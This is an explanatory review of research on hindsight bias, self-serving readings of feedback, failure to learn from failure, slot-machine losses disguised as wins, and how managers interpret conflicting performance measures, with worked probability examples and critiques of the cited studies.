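### Does hindsight bias stop learning?

Fischhoff argued in 1975 that people test their ideas about the world by noticing when events surprise them. If they underestimate how much past events surprised them, they test their ideas only weakly and seldom have to change them. In this argument, once the outcome loses its surprise, the learner doesn't look for what went wrong and becomes more confident next time.

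The evidence is strongest for the loss of surprise. In the Nixon study, when an event people had called very unlikely occurred, they nearly always remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. However, Hoch and Loewenstein (1989) found that people were less likely to show hindsight bias when the correct answer surprised them. The most surprising failures, which people could learn the most from, may therefore be the hardest to misremember.

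There is much less evidence that people then stop looking for causes. The most direct study is Bukszar and Connolly (1988), as described in Silverstein's *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* (2025). Business students judged how an investment would do in its first year. Some saw the result and were told to ignore it, but failed to. They still considered their way of deciding adequate and saw no need to change it. Bukszar and Connolly did not follow the students to their next decisions, so the study shows that they were satisfied with their method but not whether they later improved it.

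The best-known evidence about later confidence comes from doctors. In the early 1990s, many doctors thought they could estimate the results of a right-heart catheterization, an invasive test of heart function, without performing it. Dawson and colleagues (1993) found that more experienced doctors were more confident in these estimates but no more accurate. They suggested that, because the doctors saw results in practice without first committing to a prediction, the doctors felt each time that they would have been right. This explanation is plausible, but Dawson and colleagues did not measure hindsight bias, and experience can raise confidence in other ways.

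Direct tests of whether hindsight bias raises confidence in later judgements were rare before Silverstein's dissertation, and his were larger and more detailed than most. A well-known review had asserted that the bias "undoubtedly" contributes to overconfidence, but Silverstein wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had shown such an effect on later judgements. He slightly overstated the gap. Roese and Vohs cite a horse-race betting experiment by Petrocelli and Sherman (2010), in which participants whom the experimenters had nudged towards hindsight bias became more confident and more willing to make similar bets. Silverstein himself mentions a 2011 study in which people who had the answers while taking one test became more confident about another test without them.

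### Silverstein's experiments

Participants had five seconds to decide which of two expressions was larger, such as 25 per cent of 30 or 10 per cent of 70. During training, some chose without ever seeing the correct answers, and others saw the correct answer after each choice. The hindsight group saw the correct answer first and then said which expression they would have picked. Like the doctors, they learned the results without first predicting them. Everyone then estimated how many of 45 new problems they would get right.

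Three pilot studies had mixed results. In an online pilot with 192 people, the hindsight group expected 27.5 correct answers out of 45, compared with 23.5 for people who never saw answers. Silverstein had not asked about confidence before training, so although this seemed to support the old assumption, he couldn't tell whether the hindsight group had gained confidence or the other group had lost it. A pilot with 100 students found no significant difference. In the last pilot, with 309 people, he asked about confidence before training too. Among those who trained on 25 hard problems, expected scores rose by 7 percentage points in the hindsight group and fell by 6 in the group without answers, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

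The two main studies gave clearer results. In Study 1, 842 people trained online on either 8 or 25 problems. In Study 2, 199 students trained in a laboratory on 25 problems, and the group that never saw answers was left out. In the table, the hindsight groups' training scores are the scores they said they would have got, and the changes for Study 1 are for people who trained on 25 problems.

| Study and training | Training score | Expected test score | Change since before training |
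|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, answers never shown | 75% | 56% | −7 points |
| Study 1, answers shown afterwards | 75% | 66% | +2 points |
| Study 1, answers shown first (hindsight) | 86% | 64% | +2 points |
| Study 2, answers shown afterwards | 75% | 60% | +8 points |
| Study 2, answers shown first (hindsight) | 83% | 53% | −1 point |

Both hindsight groups overestimated how well they would have done, as expected, but neither became significantly more confident. In Study 1, they ended up more confident than people who never saw answers, but only because those people had lost confidence. Training on 25 problems instead of 8 did not make the hindsight group more confident either, contrary to Dawson and colleagues' explanation for the experienced doctors. All three groups did about equally well on the test. Afterwards, the hindsight group thought they had got 61 per cent right, against 56 per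 cent in the group without answers. A week later, these two groups' expected scores no longer differed significantly, while people who had seen answers after choosing remained more confident.

In Study 2, the hindsight group's confidence was also a poorer guide to who would do well. Among students who saw answers after choosing, those who scored 10 points higher on the test had expected to score about 10 points higher. In the hindsight group, they had expected to score only about 4 points higher. This partly matches what Dawson and colleagues saw in the doctors, whose confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. But on single answers, Silverstein found that the hindsight students could tell their right answers from their wrong ones as well as the other students could. A statistical model of students' choices and response times indicated that the hindsight students also gathered evidence more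 slowly and needed less of it to decide.

The students rated their feelings after every training problem, and their ratings may explain why confidence did not rise. The hindsight group felt less pleased when they thought they would have been right and less bad when they thought they would have been wrong. Believing they would have done well seemed to raise their confidence, and the weaker pleasure seemed to lower it by about as much. Students who felt worse about mistakes in training were later less confident in their wrong answers, so muted feelings may make errors harder to recognize. These explanations are tentative because Silverstein did not assign the feelings at random.

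Silverstein's experiments show that hindsight bias does not always produce overconfidence, but they don't rule out that it sometimes does. The participants were underconfident to begin with. In Study 1, they expected to score about 63 per cent on the test and scored 75. The hindsight groups also made no forecasts in training, so they had none to misremember. The experiments therefore did not test what happens to the confidence of a manager who predicts success, fails and then recalls having had doubts.

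### Hindsight bias among bankers

Evidence from working professionals is mostly correlational. Roese and Vohs report that among the 85 investment bankers studied by Biais and Weber (2009), those with more hindsight bias earned less. The bias may stop people from learning about markets, but bankers with poor results may also have more reason to misremember their forecasts, or a weak memory or lack of skill may cause both the bias and the low pay. The correlation counts against the idea that hindsight bias is a harmless side effect of being good at the job. Researchers could test causation better by measuring the bias first and following the bankers' later decisions, preferably after changing the bias in some of them at random.

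Expertise does not seem to prevent hindsight bias. Monti and Legrenzi asked 35 financial managers and 25 students to forecast an imaginary economy and to recall their forecasts two weeks later. Among those who learned the outcome before recalling their forecasts, 65 per cent of the managers and 45 per cent of the students showed the bias. The groups were too small to establish that managers are worse. Among the biased managers, larger forecasting errors went with larger memory errors (a correlation of 0.92). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a nearly correct forecast can shift only slightly in memory before it reaches the outcome.

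### The case that hindsight bias is a by-product of useful updating

Ulrich Hoffrage, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed in 2000 that hindsight bias is a by-product of updating what we know. Their model applies when someone has forgotten an earlier answer and has to work it out again. Suppose a woman guesses which of two cities is larger without knowing whether either has an airport, and she picks the wrong one. When she learns the right answer, she infers that the larger city probably has an airport, which is sensible and will help with other questions. When someone later asks what she guessed, she repeats her reasoning with the new belief about the airport, arrives at the right city, and misremembers it as her original guess.

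If this is correct, the bias and the learning should appear together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, by Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), follows up a 2023 experiment in which Groß and colleagues found both. According to the 2025 paper's abstract, people remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, even when they had learned only the values of other, similar objects, and their estimates for new objects improved at the same time. Hoch and Loewenstein likewise found that feedback made people overrate how well they would have done and also taught them to tell easy problems from hard ones.

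So hindsight bias does not prevent all learning. A person can learn a great deal about cities while learning nothing about how often her guesses are wrong. She needs to know how often she is wrong to judge when to distrust a guess or ask for help, and she can't learn this if her memory replaces old guesses with better ones. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, says that underestimating how much one has to learn "could, in the extreme" make the past seem free of surprises and leave the future full of them.

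### Rewriting the forecast and rewriting the result

Hindsight bias changes what learners think they predicted, so it differs from misreading a failure as a success, which is a mistake about what happened. Someone with only hindsight bias may know that a project failed and say it was always going to fail. But learners often judge a result by comparing it with their forecast, and either error then makes the shortfall look smaller.

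A manager might forecast 65 new customers from a campaign and decide to call it a success if the result comes within 10 of her forecast. The campaign brings in 45. If her memory of the forecast then moves 40 per cent of the way towards the result, as in Monti and Legrenzi's illustration, she remembers forecasting 57. If she also counts five doubtful enquiries as customers, her total rises to 50, and she calls the campaign a success although it fell 20 short of her original forecast.

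| Error | Remembered forecast | Result as she reads it | Apparent shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Hindsight bias only | 57 | 45 | 12 |
| Misreading only | 65 | 50 | 15 |
| Both | 59 | 50 | 9 |

The failure looks like a success only if she makes both errors. A written forecast would prevent the hindsight bias, so she would have to call the campaign a failure even if she counted the doubtful enquiries.

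One error can also lead to another, because people tend to remember their predictions as closer to the outcome they believe occurred, even when it did not. In Fischhoff's first experiment, students who were told that an outcome had happened judged it more likely, although 18 of the 24 reported outcomes were false. In the Nixon study, people's memories of their predictions shifted towards the events they thought had happened. A manager who mistakes a failed campaign for a success may therefore come to remember having predicted the success, and count that prediction as evidence of her good judgement.

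## Experiments on how people take feedback about themselves

A manager who counts doubtful enquiries as customers interprets unclear evidence in her own favour. The formal models of misreading do not include this preference for good news. Psychologists and economists have looked for it by giving participants results about their own ability and measuring how people interpret those results.

### Room to choose the standard

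People can flatter themselves most easily when nobody has defined what counts as doing well. *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects*, in Behavioral Scientist, gives the example of the writer's father, who thought caution made a good driver, and the writer's son, who thinks quick reactions do. Each would call himself the better driver, and each might be right by his own definition. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cite a survey in which 94 per cent of college professors said they did above-average work.

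In 1989, David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg asked participants to compare themselves with their peers on traits that can describe many kinds of behaviour, such as being sophisticated, and on traits with a narrower meaning, such as being punctual. Participants rated themselves more favourably on the traits with broader meanings. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how many criteria participants could use to judge themselves. Participants given more criteria thought that both good and bad traits described them better. A wish to look good cannot explain the result for bad traits. People may search for a sense in which a word fits them, and having more criteria makes one easier to find.

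In the last experiment, some participants first wrote down the criteria they were using, and this did not change their ratings. Others had to judge themselves by a list that somebody else had written, and their ratings fell. This suggests that a school district would gain little from writing down its own goals for D.A.R.E. after seeing the surveys.

None of these participants received any results, so the experiments concern which standard people choose, not how they read feedback. They also do not establish that the participants were wrong, since someone who calls herself sophisticated, and means by that that she knows a lot about wine, may be right.

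### Comparing belief changes with Bayes' rule

Most people can have good reason to think highly of themselves, even when the standard is clearly defined. In one survey, 88 per cent of American drivers considered themselves safer than the median driver. Suppose that half of all drivers are safe and never have accidents, and that half of the unsafe ones have had an accident. Three quarters of drivers then have a clean record, and each of them can reasonably conclude that they are probably in the safer half, because their chance of being safe is 0.50/0.75 = 2/3.

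Economists study how beliefs change by asking a participant how likely it is that she scored in the top half on a test, giving her a signal of known reliability, and asking again. They can then use Bayes' rule to calculate what her second answer should be, given her first.

Suppose she starts at 50 per cent, and the signal is right three times in four. If it places her in the top half, her new probability should be

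(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

If it places her in the bottom half, the same calculation gives 0.25. Suppose she instead moves to 0.70 after good news and 0.35 after bad news. She moves too little in both cases, which economists call conservatism, and she moves less after bad news than after good news, which they call asymmetry. One signal of each kind should cancel out and return her to 0.50, but if she keeps responding in the same proportions, she ends at about 0.56.

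Whether this bias would ever keep a failing learner confident depends on the quality of the signals. If each is right with probability θ, a learner whose method fails gets a share θ of bad news and 1 − θ of good news. Her false confidence grows in the long run only if

weight on good news / weight on bad news > θ / (1 − θ)

The woman in the example gives good news about 1.4 times the weight of bad news, where weight is the change in the logarithm of her odds divided by the change that Bayes' rule requires. If signals are right 55 per cent of the time, she would grow ever more certain of a falsehood, because any ratio above 1.22 is enough for that to happen. If signals are right 75 per cent of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 3, so she would eventually learn the truth.

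The feedback in these experiments is noisy, but participants know what the signal means and how often it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives a single correct answer only when they know both, so this design makes a misreading easy to identify. The experiments provide less evidence about ambiguous feedback, which people can interpret more freely.

### Does good news count for more?

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied people's beliefs about their own intelligence and beauty. They ranked participants by their intelligence test scores or by other people's ratings of their looks, then told them whether they stood above or below other members of their group. After good news, participants updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. After bad news, they gave the signals too little weight, changed their beliefs much less predictably and became averse to learning more.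 In a neutral task, where the information wasn't about them, its direction made no difference.

In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022) followed 656 undergraduates who received repeated noisy feedback about how they had done on an IQ test compared with others. The students gave good news substantially more weight than bad and changed their beliefs too little in response to either. Both biases were much weaker in a version where the students' egos were not at stake. Together, the results make a reasonable case for self-enhancement, since the same people responded better to a neutral signal than to one about their own intelligence.

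Coutts (2019), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, found no such difference. He compared participants' beliefs about their own performance, about events that would earn them money, and about events of no value to them. Participants departed from Bayes' rule in the same ways in all three settings, so Coutts cautions against treating asymmetry as a sign of motive. Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, looked only at news about money. He found that the average participant came close to Bayes' rule and that no sizeable subgroup favoured good news. He calls the results of earlier experiments "highly heterogeneous", since some papers report a stronger response to good news and others a stronger response to bad.

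One possible explanation is that the controls were poorly matched. People often make mistakes with probabilities even when their self-image is not at stake, and the size of the mistake can depend on their starting beliefs. An experimenter who compares news about the self with a neutral task has to match the starting beliefs and the strength of the signals, or an ordinary error may look like vanity. Eil and Rao used neutral tasks, as did Möbius and colleagues, so the objection can only be that the tasks were not matched closely enough.

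Kozakiewicz, whose own experiment found a strong asymmetry after good news, mentions a second possible explanation, from a 2022 study by Christoph Drobner. Drobner varied whether participants expected to learn their true rank on an intelligence test. Those who did not expect to learn it favoured good news, while those who did treated good and bad news alike. A flattering belief does little harm if nobody will ever check it. This explanation is attractive because it predicts when the bias should appear, but researchers would have to vary people's expectations in the other designs to know whether it accounts for the conflicting results.

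### Bad news that people accept and then lose

Those experiments all measured beliefs within minutes of the feedback. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, a working paper published in a journal the following year, Zimmermann (2019) also measured them a month later. Participants took an intelligence test and learned how they compared with three others. Both good and bad feedback changed their beliefs immediately afterwards. A month later, the effect of good feedback remained but the effect of bad feedback had largely faded, which an experiment that ended on the first day would have missed.

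Zimmermann attributes the change to memory. According to *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024), people in his study with poor scores were more likely to say they could not recall their feedback. They had only three items to remember, and answering "cannot recall" earned them less money than attempting an answer. The lost money makes deliberate concealment less likely, though a participant might give up a small sum to avoid typing out an embarrassing result. Rewarding accurate beliefs weakened the pattern, which suggests that people have some control over it.

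These participants knew when they received their results that they had done badly, but later stopped taking this into account. The long-run effect may be much the same as if they had misread the results. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that someone who remembers pleasant experiences more readily can end up behaving exactly like a learner with a fixed, inflated belief in their own ability, which Heidhues and colleagues had to assume. Fudenberg and colleagues also cite a study of investors who remembered the good returns on their own shares better than the bad ones, and who made worse investments later as a result. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, report overly positive memories among managers as well.

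Conlon, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes that rehearsal can also make people's memories too favourable, even when they have no motive to deceive themselves. People remember experiences better when they go over them more often, so those who mostly tell friends about their successes will remember their successes better than their failures.

### Blame when a result has two possible causes

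Feedback about a joint project is ambiguous in a way that an IQ score is not, because a poor result may be either partner's fault. Blaming the partner does not prove bias. Suppose a project succeeds only if both partners are good at the job. Anna thinks there is a 2/3 chance that she is good and a 1/2 chance that her partner is. The project fails, which on her beliefs had a probability of 1 − (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. By Bayes' rule,

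chance that Anna is good = (2/3 × 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/2

chance that her partner is good = (1/3 × 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4

A learner who gets bad feedback on work done with a partner can lower her opinion of herself by a quarter and of her partner by half, and still have reasoned correctly. If she had overrated herself beforehand, she would have blamed her partner too much without misreading the feedback. To detect bias in how she interprets the feedback, experimenters need to know what she believed about both people before she received it.

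In *What to Blame?*, Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024) found that participants' beliefs changed in a biased way when feedback depended on both their own ability and a teammate's. The bias disappeared when a random quantity replaced the teammate. This is surprising if people simply want an excuse, since bad luck would be as good an excuse as a weak teammate.

In *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), Gerhards recommends that organizations reshuffle teams occasionally so that people learn their real strengths. Someone who does badly with several partners in a row can less easily blame them. Murad adds that overconfidence seems to be less of a problem for people who work with a robot or an AI tool. This claim goes beyond the experiment, which used a random quantity rather than a tool. People form opinions about how good a tool is and can blame it for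 their mistakes, but a random quantity has no competence to judge.

People do blame luck in other settings. In *Blaming Luck, Claiming Skill*, participants did a hand-eye coordination task in which the feedback sometimes reflected their skill and sometimes was random. They credited their successes to skill and their failures to chance, and these judgements affected what they did next. They were also too confident when they blamed chance. In computer models of their choices, the pattern came partly from a distorted view of their own ability and partly from a separate preference for claiming success. These participants had to decide whether skill or chance lay behind a result, while participants in the random-quantity study had to adjust probabilities, and having to choose may make it easier for people to flatter themselves.

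Blaming circumstances can occasionally help a learner. *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases* (2021), a theoretical paper, finds that overconfident people become dissatisfied with their surroundings too easily, so they try new ones and get more chances to revise their opinion of themselves.

### Losses disguised as wins

Slot machines can make a loss look like a win. On an older machine, a player bets on one line of symbols and either wins or loses. A modern machine takes bets on many lines at once, and a spin often pays out on one line while losing on the rest. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from a game called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania. The player stakes 75 credits and gets 25 back, a loss of 50 credits, or $2.50. The machine still lights up the winning symbols, plays chimes as it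 counts the credits, and displays 25 in a box labelled "win".

The researchers obtained the game's design documents through a freedom of information request and worked through all 259,440,000 possible outcomes. The last column below follows from their figures.

| Lines played | Real wins | Disguised losses | Ordinary losses | Share of celebrated spins that lose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0% | 94.9% | 0% |
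| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% | 51% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% | 56% |

A slot machine player who bets on all 15 lines, as messages on the screen advise, will see and hear a celebration on about a third of spins, but will lose money on most of those spins. Some people in the industry understand this effect. Dixon and colleagues quote Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming as saying that "positive reinforcement hides loss."

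Students with no recent casino experience then played the 15-line game for two 15-minute sessions. Sensors on their fingers and arms recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a standard measure of arousal. Among the 40 students with usable recordings, disguised losses and real wins produced similar skin-conductance responses, both larger than those after ordinary losses. Heart rate did differ between the two, slowing most after real wins. The students were playing with the experimenters' money, which may have dulled their reactions to losing.

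Recall is more direct evidence of belief than arousal is, because a student could be excited by the chimes while knowing that she had lost. Stop Predatory Gambling's *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* (2013) reports a later experiment by Dixon's group in which players won 28 times on average. They estimated 33 wins after playing without sound and 36 after playing with it. The sound therefore accounts for less than half of the error. The visual celebration may explain the rest, or people may overestimate how often they win.

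The error is also smaller than it would be if players had counted every disguised loss as a win. If disguised losses were as common in that game as in Lobstermania with 15 lines, players would have seen about 36 of them, and counting them all would have brought the estimate to 64.

In *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines*, Dixon, Collins and colleagues (2015) divided 157 participants into groups that heard the usual winning sounds, silence or a negative sound after a disguised loss, a spin that paid back less than the bet. Those who heard the negative sound were better at recognizing these spins as losses. Every group saw the same credits on the screen and could have identified the losses by simple subtraction, so missing information cannot explain the players' mistake. Concealment cannot explain it either, since they had nobody to deceive. Nor is a flattering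 motive necessary to explain it, because the machine already presents the loss as a win.

### Ignoring a failure instead of misreading it

People do not always learn from feedback, even when it is clear. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five studies with 1,674 people using the Facing Failure game. A player sees two symbols from an invented script and guesses which one represents an animal. The player is then told whether the guess was correct. Since there are only two symbols, either result reveals the right answer. Later the player sees the same two symbols and earns a bonus for correctly choosing the one that represents a non-living object.

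People learned less after being told they were "incorrect". According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Fishbach works, players in one study with symbols got 80 per cent of the test questions right after success and 59 per cent after failure. More than 300 telemarketers answered questions about customer service, which is part of their job, and scored 62 per cent after success and 48 per cent after failure, the latter no better than guessing. *You Think Failure is Hard?* reports that the gap remained even when the bonus for learning was 900 per cent larger than the payment for taking part.

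Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach argue that people learn less from their own failures than from their successes because failure hurts their self-esteem, so they stop paying attention. In one version of the experiment, players told they were wrong remembered fewer of their own answers than players given no feedback. In another, failure lowered players' self-esteem, and those with lower self-esteem learned less. People who watched somebody else play learned as much from that person's failures as from their successes.

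Ignoring a failure is different from misreading it. If players had consistently taken "incorrect" to mean "correct", they would have repeated their mistakes and scored far below 50 per cent. Average scores at or above chance suggest that many players learned nothing from the feedback, although the average could include a few who misread it. In Rabin and Schrag's model, overlooking bad news is less dangerous than misreading it, but it can still leave someone using a method that does not work.

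The main criticism concerns how the game scores people who learn nothing. Suppose a player first picks symbol A as the animal and ignores the feedback. When the test asks for the non-living object, the consistent answer is B, which earns a point only if the experimenter called the first guess correct. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* argues that people might learn equally from both messages and still score lower after failure. It also reports an experiment that reproduced the gap by assigning success and failure retroactively, without giving any feedback.

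Some algebra makes the objection concrete. Let k be the share of answers that players learn from either message, and c the probability that they answer consistently when they have learned nothing. Then

score after success = k + (1 − k)c

score after failure = k + (1 − k)(1 − c)

The two scores add up to 1 + k, so any pair of scores gives a value for k, and then one for c. The experiments in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (2021) suit this calculation well. Keith, Horvath and colleagues repeated the game in two preregistered experiments with 520 people and added two variations. In one, players started with $2 and lost 50 cents for each wrong test answer, instead of starting with 50 cents and gaining 50 for each right one. In the other, the feedback also stated the correct answer. The last two columns show what equal learning would require.

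| Version of the game | Score after failure | Score after success | Learned from either message (k) | Consistent when guessing (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players gain money (original) | 52% | 88% | 40% | 80% |
| Players lose money | 70% | 79% | 49% | 59% |
| Correct answer not stated (original) | 62% | 86% | 48% | 74% |
| Correct answer stated | 75% | 85% | 60% | 62% |

The scores alone cannot rule out equal learning, because all the values are possible. They do not support it either, because two unknowns will fit almost any two scores. The objection also applies to the players who watched somebody else, since they had no guess of their own to be consistent with. It does not explain why people who were told they had failed remembered fewer of their answers. That poorer memory remains the best evidence that they stopped paying attention.

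In *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures”*, the original researchers accept that consistency may matter in some versions of the task but deny that it explains their results. Fishbach (2026) says in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* that a tendency to stick with one's first intuition and a wish to avoid painful news operate together in the game and are hard to separate.

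The gap between learning from success and learning from failure is easy to reproduce. Keith and colleagues found it in both of their original versions, but it was smaller and not statistically significant in both variations. The evidence that the variation reduced the gap is stronger for losing money than for stating the answer, where a direct test of the change was significant only after adjusting for personality differences. People did not learn more from failure than from success in either variation. Keith and colleagues also doubt that a wrong guess about an invented symbol is much of a failure, because nobody could feel that they should have known better.

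*Learning from failure* (2024) reports six more preregistered experiments, with 1,306 people. The gap appeared whether the message referred to "your answer" or "the answer", which counts slightly against the theory that wounded pride causes it. The gap disappeared when the task followed a rule and players were briefly taught the rule after the feedback. In some conditions, those who had failed then did better on new material than those who had succeeded. Fishbach likewise notes that people who try a question and get it wrong before seeing the answer usually learn more than people who just read the question and answer together.

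People can overlook the value of failure even when they have not failed. In another of Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's games, three boxes contain a gain of 80 cents, a gain of 20 cents and a loss of 20 cents. Before choosing a box, a player can ask where the small gain is or where the loss is. A player who knows where the loss is can avoid it and earn 50 cents on average, compared with 30 cents for a player who knows where the small gain is and chooses between the other two boxes. About a third of players asked where the small gain was.

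## Studies of managers with conflicting performance measures

In the laboratory games, experimenters told players whether they had failed, but managers usually have to work that out from several figures, which often conflict. Audia and Brion open their paper with a 2004 interview in which a *USA Today* interviewer asked Michael Eisner, then chief executive of Disney, why a takeover threat, unhappy board members and a flagging share price should not lead to the kind of shake-up that had brought him to the company in 1984. Eisner listed what was going well, including the film business, the theme parks, the sports network ESPN and cash flow. Both may have had their facts right, but they disagreed about which facts mattered, and so about whether Disney needed to change.

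### Aspiration levels and the search for changes

The standard theory of how organizations respond to results comes from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, a 1963 book by Richard Cyert and James March. An organization compares its results with its aspiration level, the line between success and failure. Managers mostly avoid changes when results are above that level. When results fall below it, they look for the cause and try changes, which Cyert and March call "problemistic search".

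Researchers call an aspiration level historical if it comes from the organization's own past and social if it comes from similar organizations. Suppose a firm's sales grew by 30 per cent last year, and this year they grew by 20 per cent while its rivals' sales grew by 10 per cent. The firm has missed its historical aspiration level but beaten its social one.

According to the theory, managers in an organization with several goals attend to them in order of importance. They concentrate on the main goal until they meet it, then turn to lesser goals where performance is poor, so poor results attract their attention.

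*Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, a meta-analysis, notes considerable conflict among studies of the theory's core prediction, that poor results prompt more change than good ones. Audia and Brion cite Henrich Greve's study of radio stations, in which an audience above the aspiration level discouraged format changes more strongly than an audience below it encouraged them. In another of Greve's studies, returns below the aspiration level did not affect how shipbuilders launched innovations.

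Raising the aspiration level does not always lead people to search more. In the experiments in *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, people chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Those with a high aspiration level tried new options less than those with a moderate one. The paper attributes this to the high level making the feedback less ambiguous about which options were better.

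### How a poor result can become satisfactory

Alexander Jordan and Pino Audia proposed an amendment to the theory in 2012. They accept that a poor result often leads decision makers to look for solutions, but argue that it can also threaten decision makers' self-image. To protect that image, decision makers may judge the result satisfactory and so see no reason to search. Earlier researchers had explained persistence after failure mainly by people's reluctance to abandon something they had invested in. Audia argues instead that the person responsible sometimes does not see a failure where a neutral observer would, according to *The Self-Enhancement Bias and Why We Should Expect Rigidity After Failure*, a profile of him from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business.

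Decision makers can reach a favourable verdict in four ways:

- They can change which measure counts. When *Business Week* ranked some leading business schools lower than their members expected, the members often dismissed the ranking and stressed other strengths.
- They can change the comparison group. Company boards usually justify a chief executive's pay by comparing the firm with others in its industry, but after poor results they tend to look outside the industry, mostly at weaker firms.
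- They can change the level of detail. A manager whose product missed its sales target can say that it helped the company "serve its customers", a goal so broad that almost any product meets it.
- They can change the imagined alternative, by comparing the result with how much worse things might have been under another plan.

The examples of business schools and company boards, from studies that Audia and Brion cite, involve statements to an audience. People can make such statements without believing them, so the examples are weak evidence of misreading. Audia also thinks that the wish to seem credible limits self-enhancement, so people ignore signs of failure only if they think a neutral observer would find the favourable reading plausible.

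### Why many measures leave room for a favourable reading

Suppose a strategy has improved nothing, but each measure of it still has a 20 per cent chance of looking good. With n independent measures, the chance that none looks good is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Number of measures | Chance that at least one looks good | Chance that more than half look good |
|---|---|---|
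| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.6% |

Extra measures help a manager who considers all of them but mislead one who picks a favourite after seeing the results. Real measures overlap, so the manager is less likely to find a good result by chance than if they were independent. If all ten always rose and fell together, the chance of finding at least one good result would be 20 per cent, the same as with a single measure.

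Choosing which measure to report also makes it easier to claim success year after year. A manager who commits to one measure has a 0.8 per cent chance of three good years in a row by luck. If she can choose among ten each year, the chance is 71 per cent. She would probably have to cite different measures in different years, though, and anyone who compared her annual reports could notice.

In Rabin and Schrag's model, a few extra measures are enough to sustain a false belief. Suppose a manager believes in a failing strategy, and her main measure is right four times in five. On average, she will become more confident in the strategy if she misreads more than 37.5 per cent of the bad results as good. Whenever the main measure looks bad, she consults three others, which are independent and equally accurate. At least one of them looks good 1 − 0.8³ = 49 per cent of the time. If she counts each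 such year as a success, her misreading rate is above the threshold.

### The radio station experiment

Audia and Brion tested whether people shift between measures in this way in their radio station experiment. The 89 students who managed the imaginary station read that its share of listeners was the most critical measure and that advertisers relied less on the time listeners spent tuned in. Share had either fallen from 5 per cent to 1 per cent or risen to 9 per cent. Listening time had either fallen from 10 hours a week to 2 or risen to 18. After a reminder that changes were costly but might help, the students decided what percentage of programming hours to change.

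| Share of listeners | Change if listening time was low | Change if listening time was high | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 56% | 38% | 18 points |
| High | 31% | 21% | 10 points |

If managers attend to goals in order of importance, listening time should matter mainly when share is high. The results do not support that prediction. The 18-point difference was statistically significant and the 10-point difference was not, so Audia and Brion conclude that the students gave weight to listening time only when it helped them see the station as successful.

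This conclusion is stronger than the figures support. A student who always gave listening time the same modest weight would plan fewer changes whenever it was high, whatever the share. The experiment would show bias only if the 18-point effect were reliably larger than the 10-point effect. The difference is 8 points, with a standard error of about 9, and it was not significant on the usual test. Audia and Brion reply that this test can miss patterns of this shape. That may be true, but the experiment then leaves open whether the students were biased.

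The students' own accounts give the theory more support. Among those with low share and high listening time, 71 per cent had raised the importance of listening time in their own assessment, compared with 50 per cent in the other three groups. Self-enhancement would explain this difference, but not why half of the other students did the same, since few of them had anything to gain by it.

Several days earlier, the students had compared themselves with the average student on 42 traits. When share was low, high listening time reduced the planned changes by 25 points among students who rated themselves highly and by 8 points among the rest. A wish to protect one's self-image would produce this pattern, but each average comes from only 9 to 12 students, and the difference between 25 and 8 could easily be due to chance.

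Another problem is that the audience figures described changes between 1998 and 2002, before the students had decided anything, so a fall did not reflect on their judgement. Audia and Brion hoped that playing the manager would make students identify with the station. If they identified with it only weakly, the experiment may have understated the bias that managers show about their own decisions.

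### Disk-drive makers

Audia and Brion looked for the same pattern in eight American companies that specialized in hard disk drives, using 88 annual observations up to 1999. They treated revenue growth as the main performance measure and profitability as the secondary one, because the industry was expanding fast and celebrated growth. Growth also correlated modestly with share prices (0.28), while profitability had almost no correlation with them (0.07). A company's aspiration level for each measure was its figure from the previous year. The researchers measured change by the number of new drives the company launched in the following year, about 15 on average.

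Among companies whose revenue growth had fallen short, those with good profitability launched fewer new drives than those whose profitability had also fallen short. Audia and Brion put the reduction at 35 per cent, but they subtracted one rate from the other. The usual method is to divide, which gives about 30 per cent. When growth was good, profitability made no significant difference. A wider sample of 26 firms, including private companies and divisions of IBM and Hewlett-Packard, showed a similar pattern.

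To check that growth was the main measure, Audia and Brion swapped the roles of the two measures. They expected a weaker pattern and report that the effect was no longer significant among the eight companies. But its size barely changed, from −0.178 to −0.174 on the scale of their statistical model, and in the wider sample the swapped version was significant and slightly larger than the original. Firms with a good figure on either measure tended to make fewer launches than firms that had missed on both. Managers who take comfort from whichever measure looks good would behave this way, but so would managers who wait for both measures to agree before acting.

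The study does not cover the companies' later results, so it cannot show that launching fewer drives was a mistake. Records of accidents and near misses are more useful here because they can show what happened after an organization ignored a warning.

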